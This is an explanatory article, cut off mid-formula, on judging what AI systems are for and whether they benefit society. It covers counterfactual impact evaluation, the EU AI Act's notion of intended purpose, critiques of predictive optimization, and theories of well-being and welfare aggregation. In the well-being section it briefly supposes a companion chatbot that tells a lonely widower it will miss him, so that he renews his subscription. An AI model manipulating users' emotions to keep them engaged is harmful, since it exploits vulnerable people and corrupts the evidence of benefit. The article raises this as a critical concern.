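# Assessing the purpose and societal impact of AI systems, and increasing their benefit to society

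## What does it mean to assess an AI system's purpose and its effect on society?

Assessing an AI system's purpose and its effect on society means stating what problem the system should solve and for whom, finding out what it changes in people's lives, and judging whether those changes are good. The systems range from tools built for one task, such as software that helps radiologists read scans, to general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, which can do many tasks their developers did not specify in advance. Developers of both commonly say that their work benefits society. Evidence can test much of that claim, but part of it is a value judgement that measurement cannot settle.

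Most of the ideas used to assess an AI system's purpose and its effect on society are older than AI. Much of the vocabulary comes from evaluators of development aid. The practice of forecasting effects before a project starts comes from environmental law, and the principle that one should do good as well as avoid harm comes from medical research ethics.

### Purpose, effect and value

A purpose specifies a problem, the people who have it, and the change that would count as solving it. "Raising maize yields for smallholders in this district who now get no expert advice" is a purpose because someone could later check whether their yields rose, while "helping farmers" is too vague to assess.

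How the system affects people is a separate, empirical question. It covers everyone whose life the system changes: the farmer who uses it, the neighbour whose well collects the extra fertiliser, and the adviser whose job disappears. Whether the result is good is a normative question. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) makes this distinction and finds both questions hard. The empirical question is hard because effects spread widely and unevenly, and it is difficult to separate the effects of AI from those of other technologies or social changes. On the normative question, almost everyone agrees that AI should respect privacy, but most people would presumably give up some privacy for life-saving medical treatments, and they would disagree about how much.

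People can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. A system's worthy aim is not evidence that its effects are good. Even after measuring a rise in crop yields, an assessor still has to judge whether a gain to farmers who own phones justifies a loss to those who don't.

### From an accurate answer to a better harvest

Evaluators need several words for what people usually call "results", because an AI system can give correct answers without changing outcomes. Suppose a company builds a chatbot that gives farmers advice about their crops. Agronomists check a thousand of its answers and find nearly all of them correct, but the harvest is the same as it would have been without the chatbot.

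| Term | Meaning | In the crop-advice case |
|---|---|---|
| Output | What the system produces | Answers about seed, pests and planting dates |
| Outcome | What then changes in people's lives | Farmers plant earlier; harvests grow, or do not |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened without the system, including with the best non-AI alternative | The same season with no chatbot, or with a radio programme giving the same advice |
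| Impact | The part of the change that the system caused | The harvest with the chatbot minus the harvest in the counterfactual |
| Theory of change | The stated chain of steps from output to expected benefit | The farmer asks, gets a sound answer, believes it, can afford to act on it, acts in time, and harvests more |

These figures, also invented, show how the counterfactual changes the estimated impact. Farmers with the chatbot harvested 2.0 tonnes per hectare last year and 2.6 this year, so the company reports a gain of 0.6. Similar farmers without it went from 2.0 to 2.4 because the rains were good, so the chatbot's impact is about 0.2 tonnes per hectare. If a radio programme would also have brought yields to 2.6, the chatbot added nothing over the best alternative, and the choice between them depends on cost and reach.

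Evaluators use the word "impact" in different ways. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), a standard reference among aid agencies, defines "impacts" as the higher-level or longer-term effects of an intervention, such as lasting changes in well-being or social norms, and the counterfactual as the situation without the intervention. It also notes that some people reserve "impact evaluation" for studies with an explicit counterfactual. This causal sense is more useful for judging a developer's claim, because a system deserves no credit for a large and lasting change that would have happened anyway. Readers need to know which comparison an evaluator used. The UK government, in its *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (updated July 2025), asks officials to document precisely what "business as usual"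 is before they introduce the AI.

If a chatbot gives farmers accurate answers but their harvests do not improve, evaluators can look to the theory of change for the reason. Perhaps the recommended seed was not on sale, the farmers could not borrow to buy it, or they already knew what the chatbot told them. Any of these could be true even if the farmers used the chatbot heavily. The Center for Global Development's *GenAI evaluation playbook brief* points out that students can use tutoring apps a great deal without learning, and that an unhealthy eater can talk to a chatbot every day and keep the same diet.

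Evaluators in international development therefore test AI systems at four levels, described in IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI*. The first is whether the model is accurate, reliable and unbiased, which is the only level the agronomists in the example tested. The other three are whether people can reach, understand and use the product, whether it changes their behaviour as intended, and whether that change improves their lives at scale.

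### Who can assess what

A model usually reaches the people it affects through three parties, each of which can see things the others cannot. A developer trains the model, a company builds a product on it (here, the chatbot), and an organization deploys the product (here, perhaps a ministry of agriculture). One firm may fill more than one of these roles.

A model's developer knows what data went into it, how much computing power and energy the training took, and who labelled the data and on what terms, but often knows little about where the model ends up. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared the published evaluations in 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result and put it in context) on seven subjects: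 bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

On how fully they reported evaluations, developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Some of that gap probably comes from how the team gathered its material, since a search for published evaluations will mostly find papers that contain one. A detailed report can also describe a poor test. Still, outsiders did thorough work on bias and harmful content, which they can test by using the model. They had almost nothing on moderation labour, and only 8% of developers' reports mentioned it. Outsiders can't supply the missing information because only the companies have it. In one of the team's ten interviews with people at developers, an interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption,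 directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

The company behind the product sees who uses it, what they ask and when they give up. It can also run an A/B test, showing two versions to different users and comparing what they do. But it seldom sees what happens in the field. The deploying body has the best view of that, since it knows what farmers did before and may hold records of their harvests. It also decides who gets access, which makes possible a randomised trial, a study that assigns access by chance so that evaluators can attribute differences in outcome to the system. The UK government guidance notes that officials can often control access to a digital tool more precisely than access to, say, a new road, and suggests randomising who gets the tool, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use it.

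Legal duties do not follow this division closely. Under the EU AI Act, most obligations fall on providers and developers. The Tech Policy Press commentary *Beyond Safe Models* argues that deployers' duties are mainly procedural, such as keeping records, and that monitoring after release focuses on technical performance, with little attention to wider social effects. If that is right, deployers have the least obligation to find out whether a system helps anyone, even though they are best placed to do so.

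### Where the practice comes from

Formal impact assessment began in environmental policy. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to publish a detailed statement of the likely environmental effects and the alternatives before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. An agency must examine and disclose the consequences, but it may still go ahead. Many countries copied the Act. Social impact assessment developed alongside environmental assessment, and the OECD's definition of it covers intended and unintended consequences, both positive and negative. Later standards for AI impact assessment follow this tradition.

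Technology assessment started at about the same time. In 1972 the US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment to give it early warning of what new technologies might do, and the founding statute named beneficial effects as well as adverse ones. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. By then, several European parliaments had similar bodies.

The principle of beneficence came to AI ethics through medicine. Under the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out the ethics of research on human subjects in the United States, researchers should do no harm and also maximise possible benefits. Many of the groups that began writing AI ethics codes in the late 2010s borrowed from this tradition. AI4People, a European initiative, listed beneficence in 2018 as a principle separate from the avoidance of harm. The tradition fits AI imperfectly because rules for human-subjects research historically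 dealt with harms and benefits to individuals much more than with those to groups or whole societies, according to an analysis that the law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes in *What does safe responsible AI really mean?*. A research ethics board can judge whether a trial is worth the risk to the people enrolled in it, but a general-purpose model has social effects on people who never enrolled.

"AI for good" programmes took a more direct approach, picking worthy problems and building systems for them. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, held its first AI for Good summit in 2017, and companies, governments and universities have started many programmes since. Their projects track endangered species, collect litter from the sea floor and assist mediators in conflicts. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) object that the people behind such projects rarely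 explain what they mean by "good", often using the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals in place of a definition, and can overlook the exploitation of data workers and natural resources. They add that many projects have never been evaluated for their actual effects. They propose an audit in which auditors ask a project's leaders about its purpose and theory of change, then examine its social, environmental and economic effects.

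Organisations outside this movement also point to the lack of evaluations. The UK government acknowledges in its guidance that few impact evaluations of AI exist. J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, calls completed studies of AI in the social sector "still scarce" in its *AI Evidence Playbook*.

### The asymmetry between harm and benefit

Regulators have laws, tests and thresholds for assessing harm from AI systems. The EU AI Act bans some uses, imposes duties on those it classes as high-risk, and presumes that a general-purpose model has high impact once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold that a regulator can check. The Act has nothing comparable for benefit, an omission criticized in *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk* (Prainsack and Forgó, *Nature Medicine*, 2024). The paper argues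 that examining only risk could hold back an application whose public value outweighs its dangers. It adds that such regulation doesn't help identify innovation that earns money without solving any social problem. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* also faults the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis.

The gap also exists outside Europe. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten instruments, including the EU Act, UNESCO's ethics recommendation, the US government's voluntary risk framework, an international management standard, a safety benchmark from Stanford and a corporate toolkit. None requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. The reviewers graded coverage of impact as "partial" in eight instruments and "none" in two. The individual grades deserve some caution because the reviewers assigned them themselves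 and use them to argue for a certification scheme. The main finding does not depend on the grades, since anyone can check the ten texts for a requirement to show benefit.

The measurement of harm also has problems. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) reports many competing taxonomies of harm and no agreement on a comprehensive one. It finds no consensus taxonomy of benefits either, and far less work towards one. All seven subjects in the study by Reuel and colleagues are harms or costs, yet developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact has declined over time. Research on positive alignment, which aims to build AI that actively supports human flourishing while remaining safe, has begun to add to the work on benefits.

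One explanation for this is that the tools of risk management suit harms that people can define, measure and reduce, while questions about social value or who benefits tend to be left out. Papakonstantinou and colleagues make this point, drawing on earlier work by Saari and Mügge. Once a company has shown that its risks are acceptably low, nobody presses it to show anything more, so it aims only to meet the minimum standard.

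Disagreement about values must also be part of the reason. People with very different ideas of a good life can agree that a health app should not leak their records, but they will agree less easily on what the app should do for them. That makes a prohibition easier to write than a goal. Such disagreement cannot be the full explanation, though, because people hardly dispute the desired result for many systems. Few would object to a larger harvest as a goal for the crop-advice chatbot, for example.

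Timing is also a partial explanation. A laboratory can test before release whether a model produces dangerous instructions, but a benefit appears only after somebody has used the system for a while in a particular place. Many harms also arise only in use. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) finds a significant gap between the points at which evaluators measure and the points at which real-world harms occur.

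The remaining explanation is commercial. If buyers cannot tell a system that helps from one that is only advertised as helpful, they discount both claims, and a company that pays for good evidence gets little in return. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, while only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject. The sample is small, and the questions concerned responsible practice in general more than proof of benefit. Companies have plenty of inexpensive data on how much people use their products, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that use does not prove value, even if people seem unlikely to keep returning to something that does them no good. They cite the history of social media, where engagement tracked attention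 and revenue and was, in their view, never a good proxy for well-being.

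## What is the system for, and is AI the right means?

People need to define what would count as helping before they can measure whether a system helps. Australian government officials who plan to use AI do this on a form, where they describe the problem, the purpose of using AI, the alternatives without it, the people it may affect and the benefits they expect, in that order. The template in ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard for AI impact assessments, covers some of the same topics, but the Australian form is especially useful here because it starts with the problem rather than the technology.

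### Writing a purpose statement

The instructions require officials to start by describing the problem without mentioning AI or any other solution. This keeps them from writing "we have no chatbot", which assumes that the agency should buy one. The government's example of a problem is an agency that gets so many public submissions that its staff struggle to engage with the detail in time. A missed opportunity also counts as a problem.

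They then explain how the AI will address that problem. The explanation can do little more than restate the problem as a goal. Here, the agency wants to process submissions faster and engage with them in more depth. These goals can conflict. Software that summarises every submission would save time, but officials might read less of what people wrote, so the agency needs to measure both speed and depth of engagement.

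Officials next consider non-AI alternatives, which may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. This agency could hire temporary staff or give people a structured form. Officials also list everyone the system may affect, directly or indirectly, perhaps in a workshop with a varied group of colleagues.

Finally, they set out the expected benefits for those people, using specific metrics or a qualitative analysis, and consider whether AI suits the task better than the alternatives. Officials must be able to check the metrics after deployment. It helps to choose them in advance, because most large projects improve at least one measure, and a team that chooses afterwards can pick whichever one improved.

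Suppose a housing office starts with the purpose "use AI to modernise applications for housing support". It could rewrite this as follows (the figures are invented).

| Step | The housing office's answer |
|---|---|
| Problem | Four in ten applications arrive incomplete. Those applicants wait nine weeks for a decision; everyone else waits three. |
| Purpose | Help people send a complete application at the first attempt, so that those who qualify get support sooner. |
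| Non-AI alternatives | Shorten the form; fill in income from tax records; put more staff on the phone line. |
| Affected people | Applicants, including those with little English or no internet; relatives and charities who help with forms; caseworkers; landlords waiting for rent. |
| Benefits and metrics | Within a year, incomplete applications fall from 40% to 15%, and eligible people wait less. Wrongful refusals do not rise. The office reports results by language group and compares them with a branch that only shortened the form. |

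The office can test whether the system achieves the rewritten purpose, which it couldn't do with the original. Rewriting the purpose may also show that the office doesn't need AI. If most incomplete applications lack proof of income, and the tax authority already holds it, filling it in automatically from tax records would solve most of the problem.

The form has limits. A team that has already signed a contract can work backwards from the product to a problem that fits it, and the five questions don't set a minimum benefit.

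### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar-sounding concept, "intended purpose", which serves a different function. Article 3 defines it as the use the provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales material determine the intended purpose.

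Under this definition, a purpose can be just a use, such as "ranking applicants for entry-level retail jobs". It doesn't have to include a problem, or a change in anyone's life that would count as solving it. Article 3 also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a system could perform well in the legal sense while the shops that use it hire no better staff than before.

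A provider's legal duties depend heavily on this description, because it helps decide whether the Act classes the system as high-risk. A system can be high-risk through product safety, for example as a safety component in a medical device, or through a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam scoring or credit scoring. A company could therefore have few duties when it sells software for summarising meetings and many when it sells the same software for ranking job applicants. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

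Customers can also change a system's purpose after they buy it. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, or substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk, takes on the provider's duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system assessed for ranking outside applicants. Its personnel department then uses the system to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. CERRE thinks this would probably count as a substantial modification. It is less sure about smaller changes, such as lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, which can alter who is at risk without any change to the code.

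Providers write the description themselves, so they have a reason to keep it narrow for regulators and broad for customers. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a sentence in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses will not be enough to avoid that classification if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. The Commission published the guidelines for consultation in May, and they are not binding.

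### When a model has no single purpose

This approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its provider can't list everything people will do with it. Under the Commission's draft, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses counts as intending those uses. Read literally, this makes a chatbot advertised for any task a high-risk system for hiring, marking exams and assessing credit.

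*How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a rival reading, in which most of the responsibility should move to the deployer because general-purpose systems have no specific intended use and making something possible differs from intending it. This reading would let providers profit from sensitive uses without having to examine any of them, while the Commission's would hold providers responsible for settings they know little about.

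Under Article 25, the original provider must normally give a new provider documentation, technical access and information about known failures. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A firm that builds a hiring tool despite such a warning would take on all the duties of a provider with no right to that help.

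CERRE's examples show that it can be hard to tell when a user of a general-purpose system becomes the provider of a high-risk one. A company that builds a tool on a general-purpose system to filter and rank CVs clearly becomes a provider, even if it hasn't changed the underlying model. CERRE finds two other cases unclear. In one, a company gives every employee a general assistant, and personnel staff use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates but do the ranking themselves. In the other, university lecturers use an assistant to write exam questions and sample answers, then mark by hand. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input. Companies like these would gain from a high threshold, but the cases are still hard to classify.

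AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, make it harder still. An agent with access to a company's files and email might take steps towards a hiring decision even though no one deployed it for hiring. CERRE considers Article 25 a poor fit for systems whose purpose emerges from their behaviour.

One remedy is to assess each use separately. An assessor can write a useful purpose statement, with alternatives and metrics, for "comparing candidates' qualifications" but not for a whole model. This works well for uses that are common or that someone has built a product around. However, the list of uses will never be complete, and the same use can have different effects in different settings. Comparing candidates with AI matters more at a firm that rejects most applicants before the interview stage than at one that interviews everybody.

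Assessing each deployment deals with that difficulty, since the university or employer knows what its staff did before and what else it could have bought. The Act requires a limited version of this. According to a commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, public authorities must assess the impact on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, as must anyone who uses one to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. That assessment concerns rights more than benefits. It also applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so it would miss the personnel department's assistant if lawyers decided that summarising CVs fell outside the class. Assessing every deployment would also require thousands of small organisations to examine the same model, each knowing little about how it works.

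The remaining remedy is to study what people do with the model. A developer can take a random sample of conversations, remove identifying details, and count how many involve each task. In CERRE's company, this would show whether personnel staff mostly tidy up job advertisements or compare candidates, which the developer could not learn from any document written beforehand.

Records of use have revealed such gaps in narrower systems. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) cites documents showing that Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year. The paper also describes how Amazon marketed its face-matching service with confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%, then said that police should set the threshold to at least 95%. At least one police customer said it hadn't known it needed to change the default.

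Usage data is available only after release, when the system has already affected people. It also shows how often people do something, which is a poor guide to how much it matters, since one question about chest pain may matter more than a thousand requests for help with emails. Heavy use doesn't prove value either. Even so, usage data is the best way to find uses that nobody foresaw. Developers could use it to decide which uses to assess properly, and leave deployers to assess particular workplaces where the stakes are high.

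### Purposes that fail before anyone counts the harm

A purpose can be specific and still describe something no system can do. Raji and colleagues argue that most debate about AI ethics assumes the systems work and focuses on whether they are fair or open to misuse. But a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" uses 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, drawn from a database of AI incidents and controversies. In each case, the technology was presented as AI or data-driven, and its failure caused the reported harm. In one, Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment-benefit fraud.

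Many of the failures came from bad engineering or false advertising. Idaho, for instance, built a formula to limit Medicaid assistance for people with disabilities. The records used to build it were so faulty that the builders had to discard two-thirds of them. That is a reason to scrap the formula, but a better formula might still serve the same purpose.

Better engineering won't help when the task itself is impossible. Raji and colleagues call a task conceptually impossible when the data have no plausible connection to what the system is supposed to predict, as with software meant to detect criminality from a person's face. A task is practically impossible when the necessary data don't exist. Predictive policing would need accurate records of where and when crimes happen, but police records also reflect which victims report crimes and where officers patrol.

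Raji and colleagues write that deployed AI systems "often do not work", but their study cannot show how often systems fail, because they selected cases of failure. Their examples of language-model errors also predate today's models. Neither limitation makes a conceptually impossible task possible, because a more capable model still can't find a relationship that doesn't exist. But someone has to show that the relationship doesn't exist, and Raji and colleagues concede that such arguments sometimes rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds. They also accept that a task may be practically impossible for one developer and feasible for another with better data.

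The EU now bans the use of AI for some purposes that critics consider impossible to achieve. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a much larger class of systems, including some that predict fairly well. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. One example is a college admitting applicants according to their predicted first-year grades. The term doesn't cover admission by a fixed test-score threshold or by software that imitates past admissions officers. The team reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples,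 and examined eight in detail, including tools for bail, child-welfare investigations, hiring and loans.

Their basic objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model might correctly predict that two students will drop out, one because she is failing and the other because he is moving to another city. Tutoring could help her but not him. The decision can also change the outcome. For example, setting a higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. In another case, hospitals had been putting patients with asthma in intensive care, which lowered their risk of readmission, so a model trained on the hospital records learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk.

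Other objections concern what the model predicts and how well. Optum's ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra care, predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs, but people who struggle to get care may have low costs even when they are very ill. The health-software company Epic claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A later study of the tool in use found a score of 0.63.

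Wang and colleagues add that statistical fairness criteria can conflict when groups have different underlying rates, that people learn to game the models, and that a proper appeals process uses up the time automation was supposed to save. They conclude that people should presume any such system illegitimate until its developer has answered these objections.

Defenders of prediction reply that the alternatives may be worse, since human judgement is often inconsistent and biased. Wang and colleagues also describe Johnson and Zhang's case against fixed eligibility rules, which is that the rules are crude, officials rarely test them, and interest groups lobby to have their members included. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test their rules, that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning, and that officials who hold a lottery among qualified applicants at least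 admit that nobody can tell who will do best. They concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would have the same flaws or cause other serious harm. A good purpose statement should therefore compare the system with its alternatives.

Another reply, from Kleinberg and colleagues, is that a prediction is enough for many decisions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, since the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues say they found no real-world problem in their analysis where a prediction was enough to identify the best intervention. That is a demanding standard, because a prediction could improve on current practice without identifying the best intervention.

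The conclusion is also stronger than the evidence supports. Wang and colleagues checked eight systems for seven flaws, and in 34 of the 56 combinations they had only partial or circumstantial evidence, sometimes from a similar system or from their own reasoning. They reasonably blame this largely on secretive developers and a lack of research, but missing evidence doesn't show that a flaw is present. They also judge the systems against developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A developer who claimed only to improve on the current rule would be harder to refute.

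Their case for putting the burden of proof on developers is most convincing where a government imposes something serious, such as detention before trial, on people who can't go elsewhere. They don't apply the same standard to a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday. In either case, a system's purpose is the result it is meant to achieve, such as keeping students who would stay if they had more help, and not just a prediction of which students will drop out. Stating the purpose this way leads officials to ask which help works.

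### Catching fraud or getting people their benefits

A government can also use AI for achievable purposes while neglecting what people most need. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Beeck Center, Georgetown University, 2026) argues that US agencies use much of their AI to address fraud, noncompliance and operational risk, and give too little attention to helping people get services. It notes that eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion in federal benefits a year, partly because the paperwork is too hard. Meanwhile, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid uses about 250 AI models to help review four to five million claims a day for fraud and other problems.

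According to the Beeck Center, the federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI across 56 agencies, roughly double the 1,757 listed a year earlier. The totals do not show what the systems are for.

The Center says that about half of recent uses are "mission-enabling", citing an analysis of the 2024 inventories, which predate the increase. That category covers work such as finance, human resources and facilities management, so the figure doesn't show how many uses detect fraud. The Center adds that "many" uses involve fraud prevention or choosing whom to audit, but gives no number. Its claim about priorities may be right, but to establish it someone would have to sort the inventory by what each system does and for whom. Even then, a small pilot would count as much as a system that screens millions of claims. The Center also describes these systems as "watching the public", which doesn't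 fit Medicare claims well because they come mostly from doctors and hospitals.

As a better model, the Center points to Wisconsin, where a state department used AI to reduce the wait for occupational licences. The department issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, which brought workers an estimated $54 million in additional wages. This is a good outcome to measure, because a nurse benefits from being able to start work sooner. But the comparison with earlier years can't separate the effect of the AI from that of extra staff, simpler procedures or more applications.

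The Center argues more convincingly that a system has failed if it catches more fraud but wrongly cuts off eligible people. An agency that measures only the money it recovers would miss this failure. To detect it, the agency could list eligible claimants among the people affected and count wrongful refusals from the start, as the housing office does.

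## What counts as a benefit, and how should gains and losses to different people be combined?

If an agency's AI system catches more fraud but cuts off some eligible claimants, it helps taxpayers and hurts people who needed the money. Whether the system did good overall depends on value judgements about what makes someone's life better and when one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Philosophers and economists give several answers to both questions, which call for different measurements and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

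### What makes a life go better

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that wealth is good only as a means to something else. A system that raises incomes therefore benefits people only if the extra money increases their well-being. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, based on satisfied desires, good experience and objective goods. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed another approach based on capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be.

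Suppose a company sells a chatbot companion to lonely older people, and a widower talks to it for three hours every evening. The company would need to measure something different under each account of benefit.

| Account | What would make his life better | What the company would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied preferences | Getting what he wants | Whether he renews his subscription; how much money he would accept to give it up |
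| Good experience | More pleasure and less distress | His mood at random moments of the day, compared with similar people who have no chatbot |
| Objective goods | Having friendship, knowledge, health and the like | How often he sees friends; his health |
| Capabilities | Being able to live in ways he values | Whether he could visit a friend or join a club if he chose to, and whether he could easily stop using the chatbot |

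The company already has most of the data on preferences, because it knows who renews. Economists came to favour preferences for a similar reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, they found pleasure and pain hard to measure and compare between people, but they could observe people's choices and value them in money.

But people can want things that do them no good. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug, free and in unlimited supply, that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. Someone who takes it satisfies a strong desire every day but seems no better off. A theorist can avoid this result by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole. The Happier Lives Institute argues that theories based on life satisfaction, which are popular among social scientists, amount to the same view. Even those desires can rest on ignorance,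 as when an orphan raised in a monastery chooses to stay because he cannot imagine any other life. Some theorists therefore count only what a person would want if fully informed, and the company can't learn that from its renewal figures.

An AI system can change the preferences that its developer then counts as evidence of benefit. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) gives the example of a platform that learns which emotional states keep people engaged and makes it psychologically difficult to leave. If the chatbot tells the widower that it will miss him and he then renews his subscription, the renewal may show only that the message persuaded him to stay.

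Measuring experience avoids some of these problems, since a craving that brings no pleasure would not count as a benefit. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, and make you believe it was real. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to write the novel, not just feel that they had. A companion chatbot raises the same doubt in a milder form. The widower may feel that he has a friend, and his mood scores would be just as high whether or not he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against dismissing the experience view for this reason alone, because the intuition against the machine could be mistaken.

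A list of objective goods would include friendship itself. Critics call such lists elitist because the lists imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. One answer is a hybrid theory, in which friendship benefits the widower only if he enjoys or wants it. Another is that believing something is good for people doesn't justify forcing it on them. The company could count friendships as a benefit and still let him spend his evenings as he likes.

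Capabilities leave more room for choice. Two men may both stay at home every night, one because he prefers it and the other because he has lost the confidence to go out, and only the second lacks the capability to go out. Capabilities are hard to measure because an option nobody takes leaves no record. The company would have to ask people what they could do, or offer some of them a lift to the club and see who accepts.

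The choice of account matters less for a system that relieves pain or prevents blindness, which is a benefit on every account, but it matters a lot for companions, tutors and news feeds. If a company finds that its users have high renewal rates and better moods but fewer visits from friends, that combination is important, and reporting only the renewals would hide it.

### Freedom as capability and as opportunity

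In *Beyond Risk*, Fourie (2025) turns part of this tradition into a form that policymakers could fill in. He proposes assessing an AI system's effect on freedom as well as its risks. Freedom as capability covers the conditions within a person, organisation or institution that enable them to act. Freedom as opportunity covers the external environment, including whether the system adds or removes options. A chatbot that teaches farmers to recognise a pest increases their capability. If grain buyers used the same chatbot's data to push down prices, they would reduce the farmers' opportunities.

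Fourie divides each kind of freedom into seven domains, taken from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Capability covers prosperity, nutrition, health, education, water, energy and housing. Opportunity covers employment, innovation, socio-economic equality, gender equality, the environment, government and safety. For each domain, assessors describe who the system would affect and how, then score three things:

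- significance, from −2 (significantly negative) to +2 (significantly positive)
- scale, from 1 (fewer than 10,000 people) to 5 (more than 10 million)
- likelihood, from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (almost certain)

Domain experts, the system's developers and affected people each separately multiply the three numbers to get a score for each domain, then add up the scores, so that any disagreement between the groups is visible. Fourie calls this method a "proto-framework" and says that the scores are for comparing assessments and do not measure impact objectively.

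Unlike most risk assessments, the form covers benefits as well as harms. It also uses goals that governments around the world have already accepted. But the line between the two kinds of freedom is blurred, since access to water counts as a capability even though a well is as external to a person as a job is. The list also omits friendship, meaning and enjoyment, so few of the companion chatbot's effects would count, except perhaps those on health.

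### Four ways to combine effects

Fourie's last step, adding up the scores, also involves a value judgement. An example with invented figures shows how much this judgement matters. A district has 1,000 people, of whom 900 live on 40,000 a year and 100 live on 2,000. A developer can build one of two systems. System A would give each of the 900 richer people another 1,000 a year, and System B would give the same amount to each of the 100 poorer people.

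In the formulas below, x<sub>i</sub> is the income of person i once the system is in place, and W is the score for the whole district. Income stands in for well-being here, but in practice assessors would also have to put income, health and other benefits on a common scale.

| Rule | Formula | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | W = Σ x<sub>i</sub> | +900,000 | +100,000 | A |
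| Sum weighted towards the worse off (here with logarithms) | W = Σ ln x<sub>i</sub> | +22.2 | +40.5 | B |
| Maximin | W = the smallest x<sub>i</sub> | Stays at 2,000 | Rises to 3,000 | B |
| Sum with a floor f | W = Σ x<sub>i</sub>, provided every x<sub>i</sub> ≥ f | +900,000 | +100,000 | A, if f is 2,000 |

The logarithmic figures depend on proportional changes. An increase from 40,000 to 41,000 adds ln(41,000/40,000), or about 0.0247, for each of 900 people. An increase from 2,000 to 3,000 adds ln(3,000/2,000), or about 0.405, for each of 100 people. On this scale, a small gain to someone on 2,000 counts twenty times as much as the same gain to someone on 40,000.

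Assessors who use a logarithm should say which of two reasons they have in mind. The factual reason is that the same amount of extra money probably improves a poor person's life more than a rich person's. Someone who holds this view can still give everyone's well-being equal weight. The moral reason, which prioritarians accept, is that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, even if it would improve a better-off person's life by just as much. An assessor who accepts both reasons would need a curve that gives more weight to poorer people's gains than either reason requires alone.

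The plain sum, the logarithm and maximin all belong to one family, which economists associate with Anthony Atkinson:

W = Σ x<sub>i</sub><sup>1−γ</sup> / (1−γ), or Σ ln x<sub>i</sub> when γ = 1

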